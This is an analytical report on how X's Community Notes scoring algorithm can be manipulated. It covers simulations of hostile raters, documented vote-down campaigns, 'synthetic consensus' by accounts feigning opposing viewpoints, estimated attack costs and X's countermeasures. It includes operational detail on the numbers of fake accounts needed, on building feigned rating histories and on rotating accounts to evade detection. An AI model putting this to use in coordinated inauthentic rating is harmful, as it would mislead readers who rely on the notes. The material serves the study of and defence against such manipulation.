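The score also undervalues accurate notes on subjects that divide people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period:

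| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful | All notes that reached Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, the share was 39%. Part of the gap may be because election notes contain more opinion and deserve to fail more often. But the model would produce a gap even if both kinds of notes were equally good, because it treats one side's rejection of a note the same way whether the note is accurate or partisan.

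The model uses only one axis of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more axes as their small dataset grew, but X still uses one. Selvam and colleagues argue that extra axes might pick up differences in taste, such as whether raters like jokes, and that a note would then have to please raters on both sides of those differences.

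One axis captures the main political divide well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they followed, and compared the results with the model's viewpoint scores in 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil and Poland. The axis matched the main divide in all of them, even when the researchers allowed for a second divide between trust and distrust of elites and institutions.

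People also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the main divide, including race, gender, age and class. On those questions the algorithm works much like an ordinary vote. Suppose five people from each political side rate a note that misdescribes a religious minority, and one person on each side belongs to that minority. If those two object and the other eight approve, this is the evenly spread 80% in the worked example, and the note appears with a score of 0.55, although the two objectors may be the only raters who know the subject. The model can also count a shared interest as agreement between opponents. For example, ten investors in the same cryptocurrency, five on the left and five on the right, could all approve a note that defends it.

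## How a minority of raters can hide accurate notes

In the religious minority example, two knowledgeable objectors could not keep a bad note off a post. The same formula determines how many objectors it takes to keep a good note off.

Suppose 60 honest contributors have rated a note, half of them at +0.5 and half at −0.5, and 27 of the 30 on each side called it helpful. Assuming X's averages of about 69 ratings per note and 0.17 for leniency, the note has a helpfulness score of 0.48 and appears. If nine more accounts, all at −0.5, rate it not helpful, its score drops to 0.39 and it disappears.

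The bridging algorithm discounts the nine hostile votes only slightly, even though they all come from one side, because 27 contributors with the same viewpoint score liked the note, so viewpoint does not explain the opposition. If the hostile accounts came equally from both sides, eight would be enough to hide the note.

The number of accounts needed to hide a note grows with the number of honest ratings it has. At the same 90% approval, four accounts can hide a note with 40 honest ratings, but it takes about 100 to hide a note with 400. These figures are rough because they are calculated with each rater's leniency and viewpoint fixed, whereas X re-estimates both as ratings come in.

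### Simulating a hostile minority

Effects on the whole system are harder to measure, because nobody knows which real raters are honest or which real notes deserve to appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* therefore uses simulated data. Researchers at Indiana University and its Observatory on Social Media created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They then generated 1.84 million ratings, spread unevenly across notes and raters as real ratings are.

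Each simulated rater adds up the terms of X's formula. They rate the note helpful about 95% of the time if the total is 0.6, and not helpful about 95% of the time if it is 0.4. The researchers tuned the model until its mix of ratings matched X's, then ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

A note counts as truly helpful here if its true values would pass X's test for publication. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish. The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful.

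| Simulated raters | Suppression rate | Pollution rate |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, and every rater rates every note | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| All honest, realistic number of ratings, no polarisation | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| All honest, but leniency varies a great deal | Above 80% | Lower than with similar raters |
| All honest, but the notes are highly polarised | Above 40% | Almost 80% |
| About 12% always vote against helpful notes | About 100% | About 100% |
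| About 20% vote only against helpful notes from one side | About 100% for that side's notes, unchanged for others | Close to 100% for that side's notes, largely unchanged for others |

The first two rows show how much the algorithm depends on having enough data. It makes few mistakes when 2,000 raters each judge all 2,000 notes. In the realistic version, a typical rater has judged fewer than 1% of the notes, and at least 30% of helpful notes stay hidden even though every rater is honest. The paper's figures for this version are slightly inconsistent. It puts both error rates at 30–40% in the most favourable realistic case, but elsewhere says that suppression was above 40% throughout.

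Many of these mistakes were small. With only honest raters, the published notes were on average 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. A note with a true score of 0.39 counts as a failure in the pollution rate, even though few readers could tell it from one at 0.41.

### What the bad raters did

The researchers tested two kinds of bad rater. "Indiscriminate" raters want to damage the system in general. They rate unhelpful notes as an honest rater would, but swap the labels on notes that deserve to appear, so they probably choose "not helpful" where an honest rater would probably choose "helpful". They do not need to communicate with each other. When they made up about 12% of raters and swapped the labels every time, the algorithm published no truly helpful notes. Blocking all of those notes took more than 20% of raters when they swapped the labels only about 70% of the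 time.

Coordinated bad raters target only helpful notes with one viewpoint, as a party's supporters might to protect its politicians. The targeted notes began to be affected when these raters made up about 5% of all raters, and at about 20% the algorithm hid all the helpful ones. The share of targeted notes that it published fell from around 20% to around 1%. It published slightly more notes from the other side.

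Targeted attackers need more accounts than indiscriminate ones, probably because voting against one side's notes looks like ordinary partisanship. The model gives these raters a strong viewpoint score, predicts that they will reject such notes, and discounts their votes accordingly. Raters who vote against good notes from both sides have no consistent viewpoint for the model to correct for.

The few targeted notes that still appeared were mostly poor. Bad raters leave unhelpful notes alone, and some of those are published by chance, so the pollution rate rises with the suppression rate. When 25% of raters were coordinated, the targeted notes the algorithm published were less than half as helpful as the ones it should have published.

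Polarisation made the attack easier. The researchers varied whether honest raters held polarised views and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side (in-group rating), from the other side or from both. Across these conditions, the share of coordinated raters needed to hide 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. In-group rating already hides many good notes when everyone is honest, so attackers have fewer left to hide. It also leaves each note with few raters from the other side, so each of those raters' votes carries more weight. Rating mostly the other side's notes also weakened the system. The system was most robust when people chose notes without regard to viewpoint.

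### Why the helpfulness filter fails

In the simulations, X's helpfulness filter caught almost all of the indiscriminate bad raters while they were rare, but stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters.

The filter checks bad raters against provisional statuses that their own votes help to set. Suppose a bad rater has judged 18 poor notes honestly and voted against 12 good ones. If the first run gives every note the right status, the rater has matched 18 out of 30, or 60%. That is below the two-thirds minimum, so the filter removes them. If hostile votes have pushed six of the good notes back into Needs More Ratings, those six no longer count. The rater's record becomes 18 out of 24, or 75%, and the filter keeps them. If hostile votes have pushed back all 12, the record becomes 18 out of 18.

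Honest raters can be worse off, because if enough hostile votes turn a good note into a Not Helpful one, that counts against everyone who approved of it. In the simulations with coordinated raters, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even at levels where it still caught a good portion of the bad raters.

The researchers blame the collapse on the filter, but their supplementary results suggest that it is not the main cause. When they repeated the simulations with the filter switched off, the results hardly changed. A few bad raters do little damage whether or not the filter removes them, and once there are enough to do damage, the filter no longer detects them. Raising its threshold would probably not help much, because the filter would still rely on a first run that the attackers had distorted.

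The filter is unlikely to exclude an account that attacks only a few notes. If an account has 30 qualifying ratings, ten can count against it and it will still pass with a score of 0.67.

### How far the result applies to X

The result is strong evidence about the core algorithm but much weaker evidence about X, because a model generated both the honest and the hostile ratings. The simulated raters follow the same formula that the algorithm uses to interpret their ratings, which in one respect makes the algorithm's job easy. Real people also disagree about things that a single viewpoint score does not capture.

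In another respect, the model overstates the algorithm's vulnerability, because its bad raters act on each note's true helpfulness, which nobody can observe in real life. They never waste a hostile vote on a note that would have failed anyway or overlook a good one. The simulated system also publishes about 20% of notes when there is no attack, compared with about 8% on X, partly because it leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings.

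The simulations cover the matrix factorization and the helpfulness filter but not the other components that X runs. Selvam and colleagues use a different method to show that the matrix factorization is open to coordinated manipulation, and they describe a safeguard that X has since added. The breakdown points of 12% and 20% therefore apply to the core of the system without its later defences.

These percentages are also shares of all raters. X's data from June 2025 contain about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 people, 12% about 138,000 and 20% about 231,000. An operation of that size is conceivable, since X has reported a bot farm of 200,000 accounts, but every account would need to qualify as a contributor and keep rating. Nobody has documented an operation close to that size on Community Notes.

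Attackers need far fewer raters if they only want to hide particular notes. The simulation assigns bad raters to notes at random, so if they make up 12% of all raters, they supply about 12% of the ratings on an average note. A real campaign can send all its raters to the same note. X's data contain about 71 ratings per note, and 12% of that is about nine people, as in the example of the note with 60 honest ratings.

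Notes on very popular posts are harder to hide because they may collect hundreds or thousands of ratings, and those are often the notes that an attacker most wants to remove. Honest contributors may also rally to a note when they notice that it is under attack. But The Decoder reports that published notes do not lock until two weeks after raters have reached agreement, which gives attackers time.

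### Five accounts in the British election

The clearest case of a small group concentrating on a few notes comes from the 2024 British general election. The news site Indicator identified five accounts that worked to keep notes off 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts connected to the Conservative Party. The five rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts as not helpful.

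The accounts also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes using identical text. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. The shared text is better evidence of coordination than the 97% figure, because strong partisans acting independently might reject nearly every note about their party but would be unlikely to write the same sentences.

Indicator found that an unusually large share of the visible notes on these posts later disappeared. It is less certain that the five accounts caused this, because many other Conservative supporters presumably saw the same posts and disliked the same notes, and their votes would have counted too. Five extra votes could well decide the outcome for a note with 40 honest ratings, but would lower the score of a note with 400 honest ratings and 90% approval by only about 0.01. To separate the group's influence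 from everyone else's, someone would have to rerun the scoring code without the five accounts and see which notes reappeared.

The group did not always succeed, and some of its arguments were correct, so hiding a few of the notes may have been justified. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, and neither the Conservatives nor X answered Indicator's questions. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes.

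### Calls to vote against a note

Other campaigns have been open. The Shadow of Ezra channel asked its subscribers to vote against the note about Jacqueline Kennedy. CJR found at least 20 other requests by Shadow of Ezra and another Telegram channel, The General, for followers to rate notes on their posts as unhelpful.

These messages prove that someone tried to organise votes, but they do not show how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors, how many followed the instructions, or whether the notes would have stayed visible without the organised votes.

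De la Fuente and colleagues describe a more convincing case, in which they looked at the ratings hour by hour. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers had claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event", and asked followers to vote against a note that contradicted this. Within an hour the note received a surge of "unhelpful" ratings, and it then disappeared. The ISD researchers conclude that the request probably led to the removal. Another event could have brought in the same voters at the same moment, but that is a much less likely explanation for a jump within an hour than for the Kennedy note's loss of status after about a day.

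The political commentator Jackson Hinkle called on followers to vote against notes on his posts 24 times during 2024. Half of those posts no longer have a visible note, but this is not strong evidence that his followers hid them, because notes on contested subjects often lose their status. MediaPost's *Journalists Make Up 'Backbone' Of Community Notes On X* quotes a Bloomberg analysis of 2,674 notes from 2024 about Russia and Ukraine, in which more than 40% disappeared after publication, not far below the share for Hinkle's posts.

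Bloomberg's analysis attributes the removals mainly to posts by Russian officials and state media, which lost 229 of their 392 notes, or 58%. But 40% of 2,674 notes is about 1,070, so those 229 would be only about a fifth of the removals. If both figures cover the same sample, about 37% of the other notes disappeared too. Bloomberg also reports that pro-Russian voices organise their followers to vote against notes. That may explain the higher rate on Russian government posts, but the high rate on other posts suggests that notes about the war would often have disappeared even without a campaign.

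### Musk's claim about governments and the media

The best-known accusation of manipulation came from X's owner, Elon Musk, who wrote on 20 February 2025 that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix it. Notes had been contradicting a claim made by both Musk and President Trump that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of President Zelensky. The notes relied on a survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, in which 57% said they trusted him.

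The Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) reports that Musk was quoting a post which argued that the institute was too close to the Ukrainian government and had received money from the American aid agency USAID. Even if that argument were right, it would show that contributors had trusted a bad source, not who rated the notes or whether they had acted together. The institute's poll was also not the only evidence against the 4% figure. CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) points out that several other surveys put Zelensky's approval at 50% or more.

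Evidence for Musk's accusation might include a group of accounts that repeatedly voted together within minutes, or logins traced to a ministry or a newsroom. X has the login data, and the ratings are public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Elon Musk says he's going to 'fix' Community Notes on X*, reports that three months before making the accusation, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that anyone could use the open data and code to re-create any note. Musk offered no such analysis with his accusation.

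Musk had made a similar claim before, when notes corrected his posts about Gonzalo Lira, a pro-Russian commentator whom Ukraine had arrested. He said then that "state actors" were gaming the system. According to Techdirt's *Community Notes Is Great Until It Challenges Elon*, the official Community Notes account replied that a note needs agreement between people of differing perspectives, which makes the system "highly resistant to gaming". The note on Musk's post soon disappeared, and a different one later replaced it.

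Governments may well try to influence notes, and a few accounts can be enough to hide one. But Musk was complaining about notes that had appeared, and to get a note published, an attacker must produce support that seems to come from both sides. De la Fuente and colleagues looked for foreign influence operations in a year of Community Notes data and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation. This leaves Musk's claim without support, although X's private data could reveal operations that the public data do not.

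At least five of Elon Musk's posts received notes in the week of 16 to 23 February 2025, and the Columbia Journalism Review found that only two of the notes were still visible a few days later. His supporters might have voted the others down, but the disappearances alone don't show whether they did, whether they coordinated, or whether X interfered.

### Missing notes without an attack

A post without a note is even weaker evidence. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked at 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterm elections, and 176 of them (93.1%) had no note.

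The unflagged 93.1% is a share of posts, although The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes a NewsGuard statement that describes it as a share of false claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) explains that the posts came from a search for 27 false claims that NewsGuard was tracking, so they are not a random sample of election falsehoods.

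Slowness explains some of the missing notes, but not all. One post presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud. It had gone more than seven months without a note and had more than 270,000 views.

A false post about an election can go without a visible note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, raters sincerely disagreed, or a hostile group voted it down. NewsGuard's count does not distinguish between these causes, so it measures how often the system fails to correct election falsehoods, not how often anyone attacks it. Helpful notes can stay hidden without any attack, as at least 30% did in the simulations when every rater was honest.

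Other studies examined notes that contributors had already written. Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, studied 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election for which contributors had written accurate notes. No accurate note appeared on 209 of them (74%). De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 notes about that election with the most votes, so a shortage of ratings cannot explain why any of these were not made public. They judged 11 of the notes to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two had been public.

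*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) follows a single rumour. In June 2026, posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late batch. An automated Associated Press feed had updated some candidates' totals about a minute before his, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. County records showed that Pratt had received 21,870 votes in that round of counting, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration also called the claim false.

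Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly refuted the rumour, but none of the 60 became Helpful. Most had plenty of ratings but no consensus. DiResta attributes this to people who wanted to believe the election was stolen and would not approve a correction, whatever the evidence. In the formula, ratings from a whole side of the viewpoint axis had the same effect as those from the nine hostile accounts in the example.

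Ordinary partisanship can produce that outcome on its own, though some raters may also have coordinated. The hurricane note had already appeared when the influencer called for votes, so the researchers could see the ratings change. The notes about Pratt never reached Helpful, so they had no loss of status to investigate. Anyone looking for a campaign against them would have to check whether the accounts that rated them also voted together on unrelated notes.

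## How a few accounts can imitate agreement across viewpoints

A group that wants to publish a bad note needs approval from both sides, so votes from its own side are not enough. This protection depends on accurate viewpoint scores, which the algorithm calculates from past ratings alone. If one person runs two accounts and spends months voting like a conservative on one and like a progressive on the other, each account gets the matching score. When both accounts then approve the same note, the algorithm counts their votes as agreement between opponents.

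Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X's Community Notes team, measured how far coordinated accounts could exploit this. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They use the term "synthetic consensus" for the appearance of agreement across viewpoints that such accounts produce.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term more broadly. It describes AI personas that spread one story through separate communities, so that people on each side see apparently independent strangers agreeing. Those personas have to convince human readers, while coordinated raters on Community Notes only need to move a note's score past 0.40.

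Selvam and colleagues ran X's published code on a copy of its public data, so they did not manipulate any live notes. The group that Indicator identified in the British election acted on the live system, but it was trying to remove notes, which it could do without imitating both sides.

### One note and three kinds of support

Suppose 20 contributors, all with a viewpoint score of +0.5, have rated a note helpful. With the averages used in the previous section, the note has a helpfulness score of 0.24, the same as the median recent note, and a viewpoint score of 0.60. Either score alone is enough to keep it hidden. The table shows the effect of five more helpful ratings, with the raters' own scores held fixed.

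| Five more helpful ratings from | Helpfulness score | Note's viewpoint score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.5, who share the first group's viewpoint | 0.25 | 0.62 | Hidden |
| Raters at 0, who look neutral | 0.34 | 0.46 | Hidden |
| Raters at −0.4, who look like opponents | 0.41 | 0.26 | Published |

Approval from five more open supporters makes almost no difference, because the formula already predicts it, but approval from five accounts that appear to be opponents gets the note published. The figures would be identical if five real opponents had approved of the note, and publishing it would then be justified.

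Even raters who look neutral have a sizeable effect, and new accounts tend to look neutral. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model's penalties pull a newcomer's viewpoint score towards zero until the newcomer has rated enough notes. They say this keeps a few early votes from giving a newcomer an extreme score by chance, but also makes the algorithm treat someone it has little information about as impartial.

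Goyal and colleagues also note that, after adjusting for viewpoint, the model gives all raters equal influence over a note's score. They propose giving more weight to raters whose past votes have reflected the quality of notes. This weakens crude attacks, such as voting at random or always along party lines, but they do not claim that it stops every strategic rater. An account that voted sensibly before starting to manipulate scores might keep much of its weight.

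An account has to imitate only one number to pass as an opponent, but human disagreement seems to be more complicated than that. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to X's data from the middle of 2026 and found a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third axis barely reduced it further. This is stronger evidence for a second axis than the Birdwatch pilot gave. Some of the agreement X now counts as bridging may therefore come from people who differ on party politics but share a distrust of official sources.

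A rule that required agreement on both axes would force an operator to imitate more kinds of rater. The operator could still fake an account's position on the second axis, because the account's rating history would determine that position too. The rule would probably also hide more good notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos did not test whether it would resist manipulation.

### Whether accounts can feign a viewpoint

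Selvam and colleagues added 100 invented accounts to the copied data, each with 100 ratings meant to give it a chosen viewpoint. When they ran the model, the accounts' viewpoint scores ranged from −0.4 to +0.4. Most real raters fall between −0.5 and +0.5, so the invented accounts covered all but the edges of that range.

An operator would only need to imitate a viewpoint roughly. When the researchers shifted the added raters by up to 0.15 from their ideal positions, 99% of cases needed at most one extra rating.

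This makes synthetic consensus different from the campaigns in the previous section. Followers of a Telegram channel may have similar rating records because they have similar opinions, but accounts posing as opponents disagree on most of the notes they rate, which makes their agreement on the target note look valuable. A search for accounts that always vote alike would be unlikely to find them after a single attack.

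### How many ratings it takes

The Manipulation Resistance Score (MRS) is the smallest number of added ratings that would lift a note over the threshold for Helpful status. The note with 20 one-sided ratings has an MRS of at most five.

Selvam and colleagues estimated the MRS for notes that were less than two weeks old at the end of January 2025, since X locks the status of older ones. For each note, their program added the rating that would raise its score the most, recalculated the score, and repeated this until the score passed 0.40. They ran the calculation once with added raters whose viewpoint scores were between −0.4 and +0.4, like those of the invented accounts, and once with scores allowed anywhere from −1 to +1, a range that includes the most extreme real raters.

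| Note's score before the attack | Share needing fewer than ten ratings, raters from −0.4 to +0.4 | Share needing fewer than ten ratings, raters from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05, the line for Not Helpful | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24, the median | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40, the line for Helpful | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be pushed over the threshold. This figure comes from the third row and uses the wider range of viewpoints. With the viewpoints that the invented accounts actually reached, it is 7.0%.

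Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, which hides how sharply the risk rises near the threshold. About 14% to 20% of the notes between the lowest quarter and the median need fewer than ten added ratings. Between the median and the threshold, probably a little over half do. A handful of accounts can therefore have the most effect on notes that have already come close to being published.

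A note that people on both sides have rejected is much harder to get published. If a note has ten ratings, split evenly between the sides, and a score of −0.05, publishing it would take about 36 more ratings, because each new approval must offset earlier objections as well as add support.

A note with more ratings is also harder to publish through manipulation, just as it is harder to hide. For a note with a score of 0.35 and an even split of raters, publication takes about ten added ratings if the note has 40 honest ratings, and about 79 if it has 400. But Selvam and colleagues found that some notes with many ratings still needed fewer than ten added ratings, particularly notes scoring between 0.2 and 0.4.

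The researchers measured "lower quality" by the algorithm's own score and did not check whether the notes were true. Accurate notes on divisive subjects can have low scores, as the notes about the Los Angeles election probably did. The 10.7% therefore includes an unknown number of notes that readers would benefit from seeing. It measures how easily accounts can override the crowd's verdict, but does not measure how many falsehoods they could publish.

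The researchers also ran the calculation in reverse and found that a few well-placed votes would push many published notes below 0.40. X's other rules make these figures less certain. One allows some published notes to fall to 0.39 before they disappear, so removing them may take more votes than calculated. Another requires a higher score for notes that attract many complaints, so removing those may take fewer.

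### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a vote against a note can increase its helpfulness score. The reason is easiest to see on the graph of the note's raters, where each rater is a point and the helpfulness score is the height of the fitted line at viewpoint zero.

In the example with 20 raters at +0.5, there are no points near viewpoint zero, so the model extends the line to get there. The line's value is 0.24 at zero and 0.54 at +0.5.

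If one more person, at +1, rates the note not helpful, the new point is far below the right-hand end of the line and pulls that end down. The 20 approving raters keep the line from falling much at +0.5, so it tilts, and its height at zero, the helpfulness score, rises from 0.24 to 0.26. If the same person rates the note helpful instead, the score stays at 0.24.

This happens only if the existing raters are close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. With X's penalties, 20 raters at exactly the same point are more than enough, but eight at +0.5 are too few. Selvam and colleagues call such cases unusual and the property arguably undesirable.

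This has some logic, because a note that appeals to moderate conservatives but not to the most committed ones is less likely to have purely partisan support. However, the model has no ratings from the other side, and a person who clicks "not helpful" presumably does not mean to help the note.

The paradox is probably more useful for understanding the score than for attacking it. In the same example, one helpful rating from an apparent opponent at −0.4 would raise the score more, to 0.29. But because of the paradox, an investigator cannot assume that every "not helpful" vote hurt a note, and would have to recalculate the score without that vote to find out.

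### What an attack would cost

To see which obstacles matter most to an attacker, Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of manipulating one note:

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

- c_m is the one-off cost of software for estimating how notes will score. It is close to zero because X publishes its code and data.
- n_v is the number of ratings needed, which is the MRS. The estimate uses ten.
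- n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating. It is one if any contributor can rate any note.
- c_a is the cost of keeping an eligible account. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and a cheap American prepaid plan costs about $3 a month.
- c_v is the cost of casting a rating, about $0.05 for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

The total is 0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05), or $30.50. Accounts make up $30 of that, about 98%. Doubling the cost of labour would add 50 cents, whereas doubling the cost of an account would add $30. This is why the researchers favoured population sampling, a defence that raises n_a and that X has since introduced.

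They consider five to 15 ratings per note typical, which would cost about $15 to $46. Widely seen notes would usually cost more.

The $30.50 estimate is too low for someone starting from nothing, because it covers only one month and an account must be six months old before it can rate notes. Paying for ten phone plans throughout that period would cost $180. The estimate also leaves out the rating histories that give the accounts their viewpoints. At five cents a rating, histories as long as those of the invented accounts would cost $5 each, or $50 for ten. The first note would then cost about $230.

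Later notes would cost less because the operator could reuse the same accounts. Ten accounts that targeted 30 notes in a month would cost about $1.50 per note. But each reuse adds to the evidence that these supposed opponents keep approving the same notes, and X may suspend them. The formula omits the risk of losing accounts, so it fits a single attack better than a long campaign.

Market prices for fake accounts offer a rough outside check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account through text-message verification. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 for an account on X. Across all platforms, it was $0.26 for accounts registered in the United States and $4.93 for those registered in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

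These prices are for a single verification, and a cheap one may not satisfy X's carrier requirement. Many vendors use virtual numbers, which platforms can recognise and block. Numbers from physical SIM cards are more convincing but cost more. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. The market prices therefore don't show that $3 a month is too high, but they suggest that phone checks alone are a weak barrier.

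Whether the real cost is $30 or $230, it would not deter a political campaign or a company with something to hide. The six-month wait may be a bigger obstacle for anyone who acts only after a damaging post appears.

### How the live system differs from the simulation

The MRS assumes that nobody else votes while the attacker adds ratings, but publishing a note attracts attention. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 43,782 published notes and found that incoming ratings rose by 39.3% when a note was published. For notes that later disappeared, they rose by 89.5%. In all, 30.2% of the notes lost their Helpful status.

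A note with fake support would be especially vulnerable to later ratings from real opponents. In the example, five accounts posing as opponents raised the score to 0.41. One real opponent at −0.5 who rated the note not helpful would lower it to 0.38, and five would lower it to 0.30. The attacker would have to keep adding accounts to offset real opponents as they noticed the note.

Real raters will not always correct the mistake, though. Chuai and colleagues found that new ratings were favourable overall after a note appeared, even for notes that later disappeared. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those with opposing records became more critical. These critics cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication. But when the researchers removed the critics' later ratings and reran the algorithm, the scores of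 the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that many notes disappear because of polarised voting rather than poor quality. The same kind of voting that would expose a planted note can therefore also remove a good one. Even a planted note that lasts only a few hours could mislead many people, since posts get much of their attention early.

The simulation also covers only the matrix factorization. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate together and a rule that a published note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side. The five feigned opponents in the example would satisfy that rule, because the attack is designed to imitate both sides. The checks for accounts that rate together are a more serious obstacle, particularly if the operator uses the same accounts on many notes.

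The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows all of a note's existing ratings when choosing each added rating. X releases ratings only after 48 hours, so an attacker trying to publish a new note sooner would have to guess how real contributors had voted, and might need more accounts.

Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. The program adds one rating at a time, choosing the best at each step. The best first choice may not belong to the best set of ten, so trying every combination might show that some notes need fewer ratings. The researchers also gave every added account average leniency, although the formula gives more weight to approval from people who rarely approve of notes.

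They do not estimate how much any of these omissions matters, so the percentages and the $30.50 are not reliable estimates of the odds and cost of fooling X today. The estimate may be reasonably close to what the core formula allowed in January 2025 for one attack on a little-noticed note. Real raters and checks for repeated cooperation would probably make a long campaign on prominent posts much more expensive.

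The weakness is much more certain than the numbers, because it follows from how the algorithm calculates viewpoint. Fake profiles have long distorted recommender systems that use similar mathematics. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reached a related conclusion, that hostile raters can hide good notes, but it used simulated ratings and a much larger share of hostile raters.

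Four of the seven researchers who wrote the synthetic consensus study work on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern on the team. They have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable, but their account of the weakness is more credible because it describes a flaw in their own product. Outsiders can check the calculations, but they would find it harder to tell whether anyone has used the method on a live note, because a successful attempt would look like real agreement in the public ratings.

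## Defences added to Community Notes

To be published on X, a note needs a high helpfulness score and must also pass checks that X has added over the years. Most of these checks test whether the note's support is as broad as its score suggests. Selvam and colleagues describe several of them, and X documents others in the ranking guide that accompanies its code. The documented delays and tag rules date from February and March 2025, and X may have changed the figures since.

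### Accounts that rate together

Correlated rater detection looks for accounts whose ratings overlap in unusual ways. X may discard the suspicious ratings, or recalculate scores without them to find notes whose scores change a lot. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best suited to countering synthetic consensus, because accounts become easier to detect each time an operator uses them together.

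If ten accounts promote the same 30 notes, every pair of them has at least 30 notes in common. Two unconnected contributors who each rated 100 notes at random from a pool of 50,000 would have 0.2 in common on average. Real contributors overlap more than that, because the same popular posts reach many of them. A strict threshold on shared notes would therefore discard sincere ratings from people who follow the same accounts.

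An operator can avoid the pattern by rotating accounts. If ten accounts were picked at random from 100 to rate each of the 30 notes, any two accounts would rate the same note less than once on average. But 100 phone plans cost $300 a month, compared with $30 for ten.

### Support from too few people

X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. In the June 2025 data, that would be about 1,150 people. If the score falls too low without them, the note needs more ratings.

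A small minority of contributors casts a disproportionate share of the ratings, and this group is more polarised than contributors as a whole. The check therefore limits sincere enthusiasts as well as attackers, and it delays notes that depend on the most diligent volunteers. It catches only heavily used fake accounts, because the average contributor has cast somewhat more than 100 ratings. A fake account that casts 100 ratings to build a history and 30 on its targets therefore looks ordinary.

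Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint axis, and sometimes more. Under the formula alone, a note with eight approvals at +0.5 and two at −0.5 scored 0.68 and appeared. The rule would hold that note back until at least two more people on the negative side approved it. It mainly delays notes about posts that circulate among like-minded people, because few people on the other side see them.

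Against synthetic consensus, whose accounts already sit on both sides, the minimum adds at most a few ratings to the attack.

### Waiting for more ratings

Many notes reach Helpful status and then lose it, so X uses a separate model to predict which ones will. X trained the model on notes that had met the Helpful standard at some point. Its inputs include:

- the reasons raters selected for their ratings
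- the number of ratings of each kind from positive, neutral and negative viewpoint scores
- whether the ratings arrived in bursts
- how contributors rated other notes on the same post

The last of these is useful because some ratings of a note are judgements about the post. If contributors have repeatedly said that a post needs no note, the next note on it will probably meet the same objection.

Community Notes holds every note that qualifies as Helpful for at least 30 minutes before showing it. If a model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status, the hold continues until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 180 minutes. Contributors can preview and rate the note in the meantime.

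The limit used to be 30 minutes, and X had set the model to delay at most 25% of the notes that ended up Helpful. In March 2025 X raised these figures to 180 minutes and 60%, so it was willing to delay more than half of these notes to avoid briefly showing notes that would not end up Helpful. Three more hours adds modestly to the median lag of more than 15 hours that ISD found, but it matters much more for the fastest notes, which have the most reposts left to prevent.

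The model can delay a note but cannot reject it. If the score is still high enough after 180 minutes, X publishes the note, so an attacker whose fake support lasts that long is only delayed. But the wait gives real opponents a chance to rate the note before the public sees it. It also makes good notes harder to hide later, because they have more honest ratings by the time they appear.

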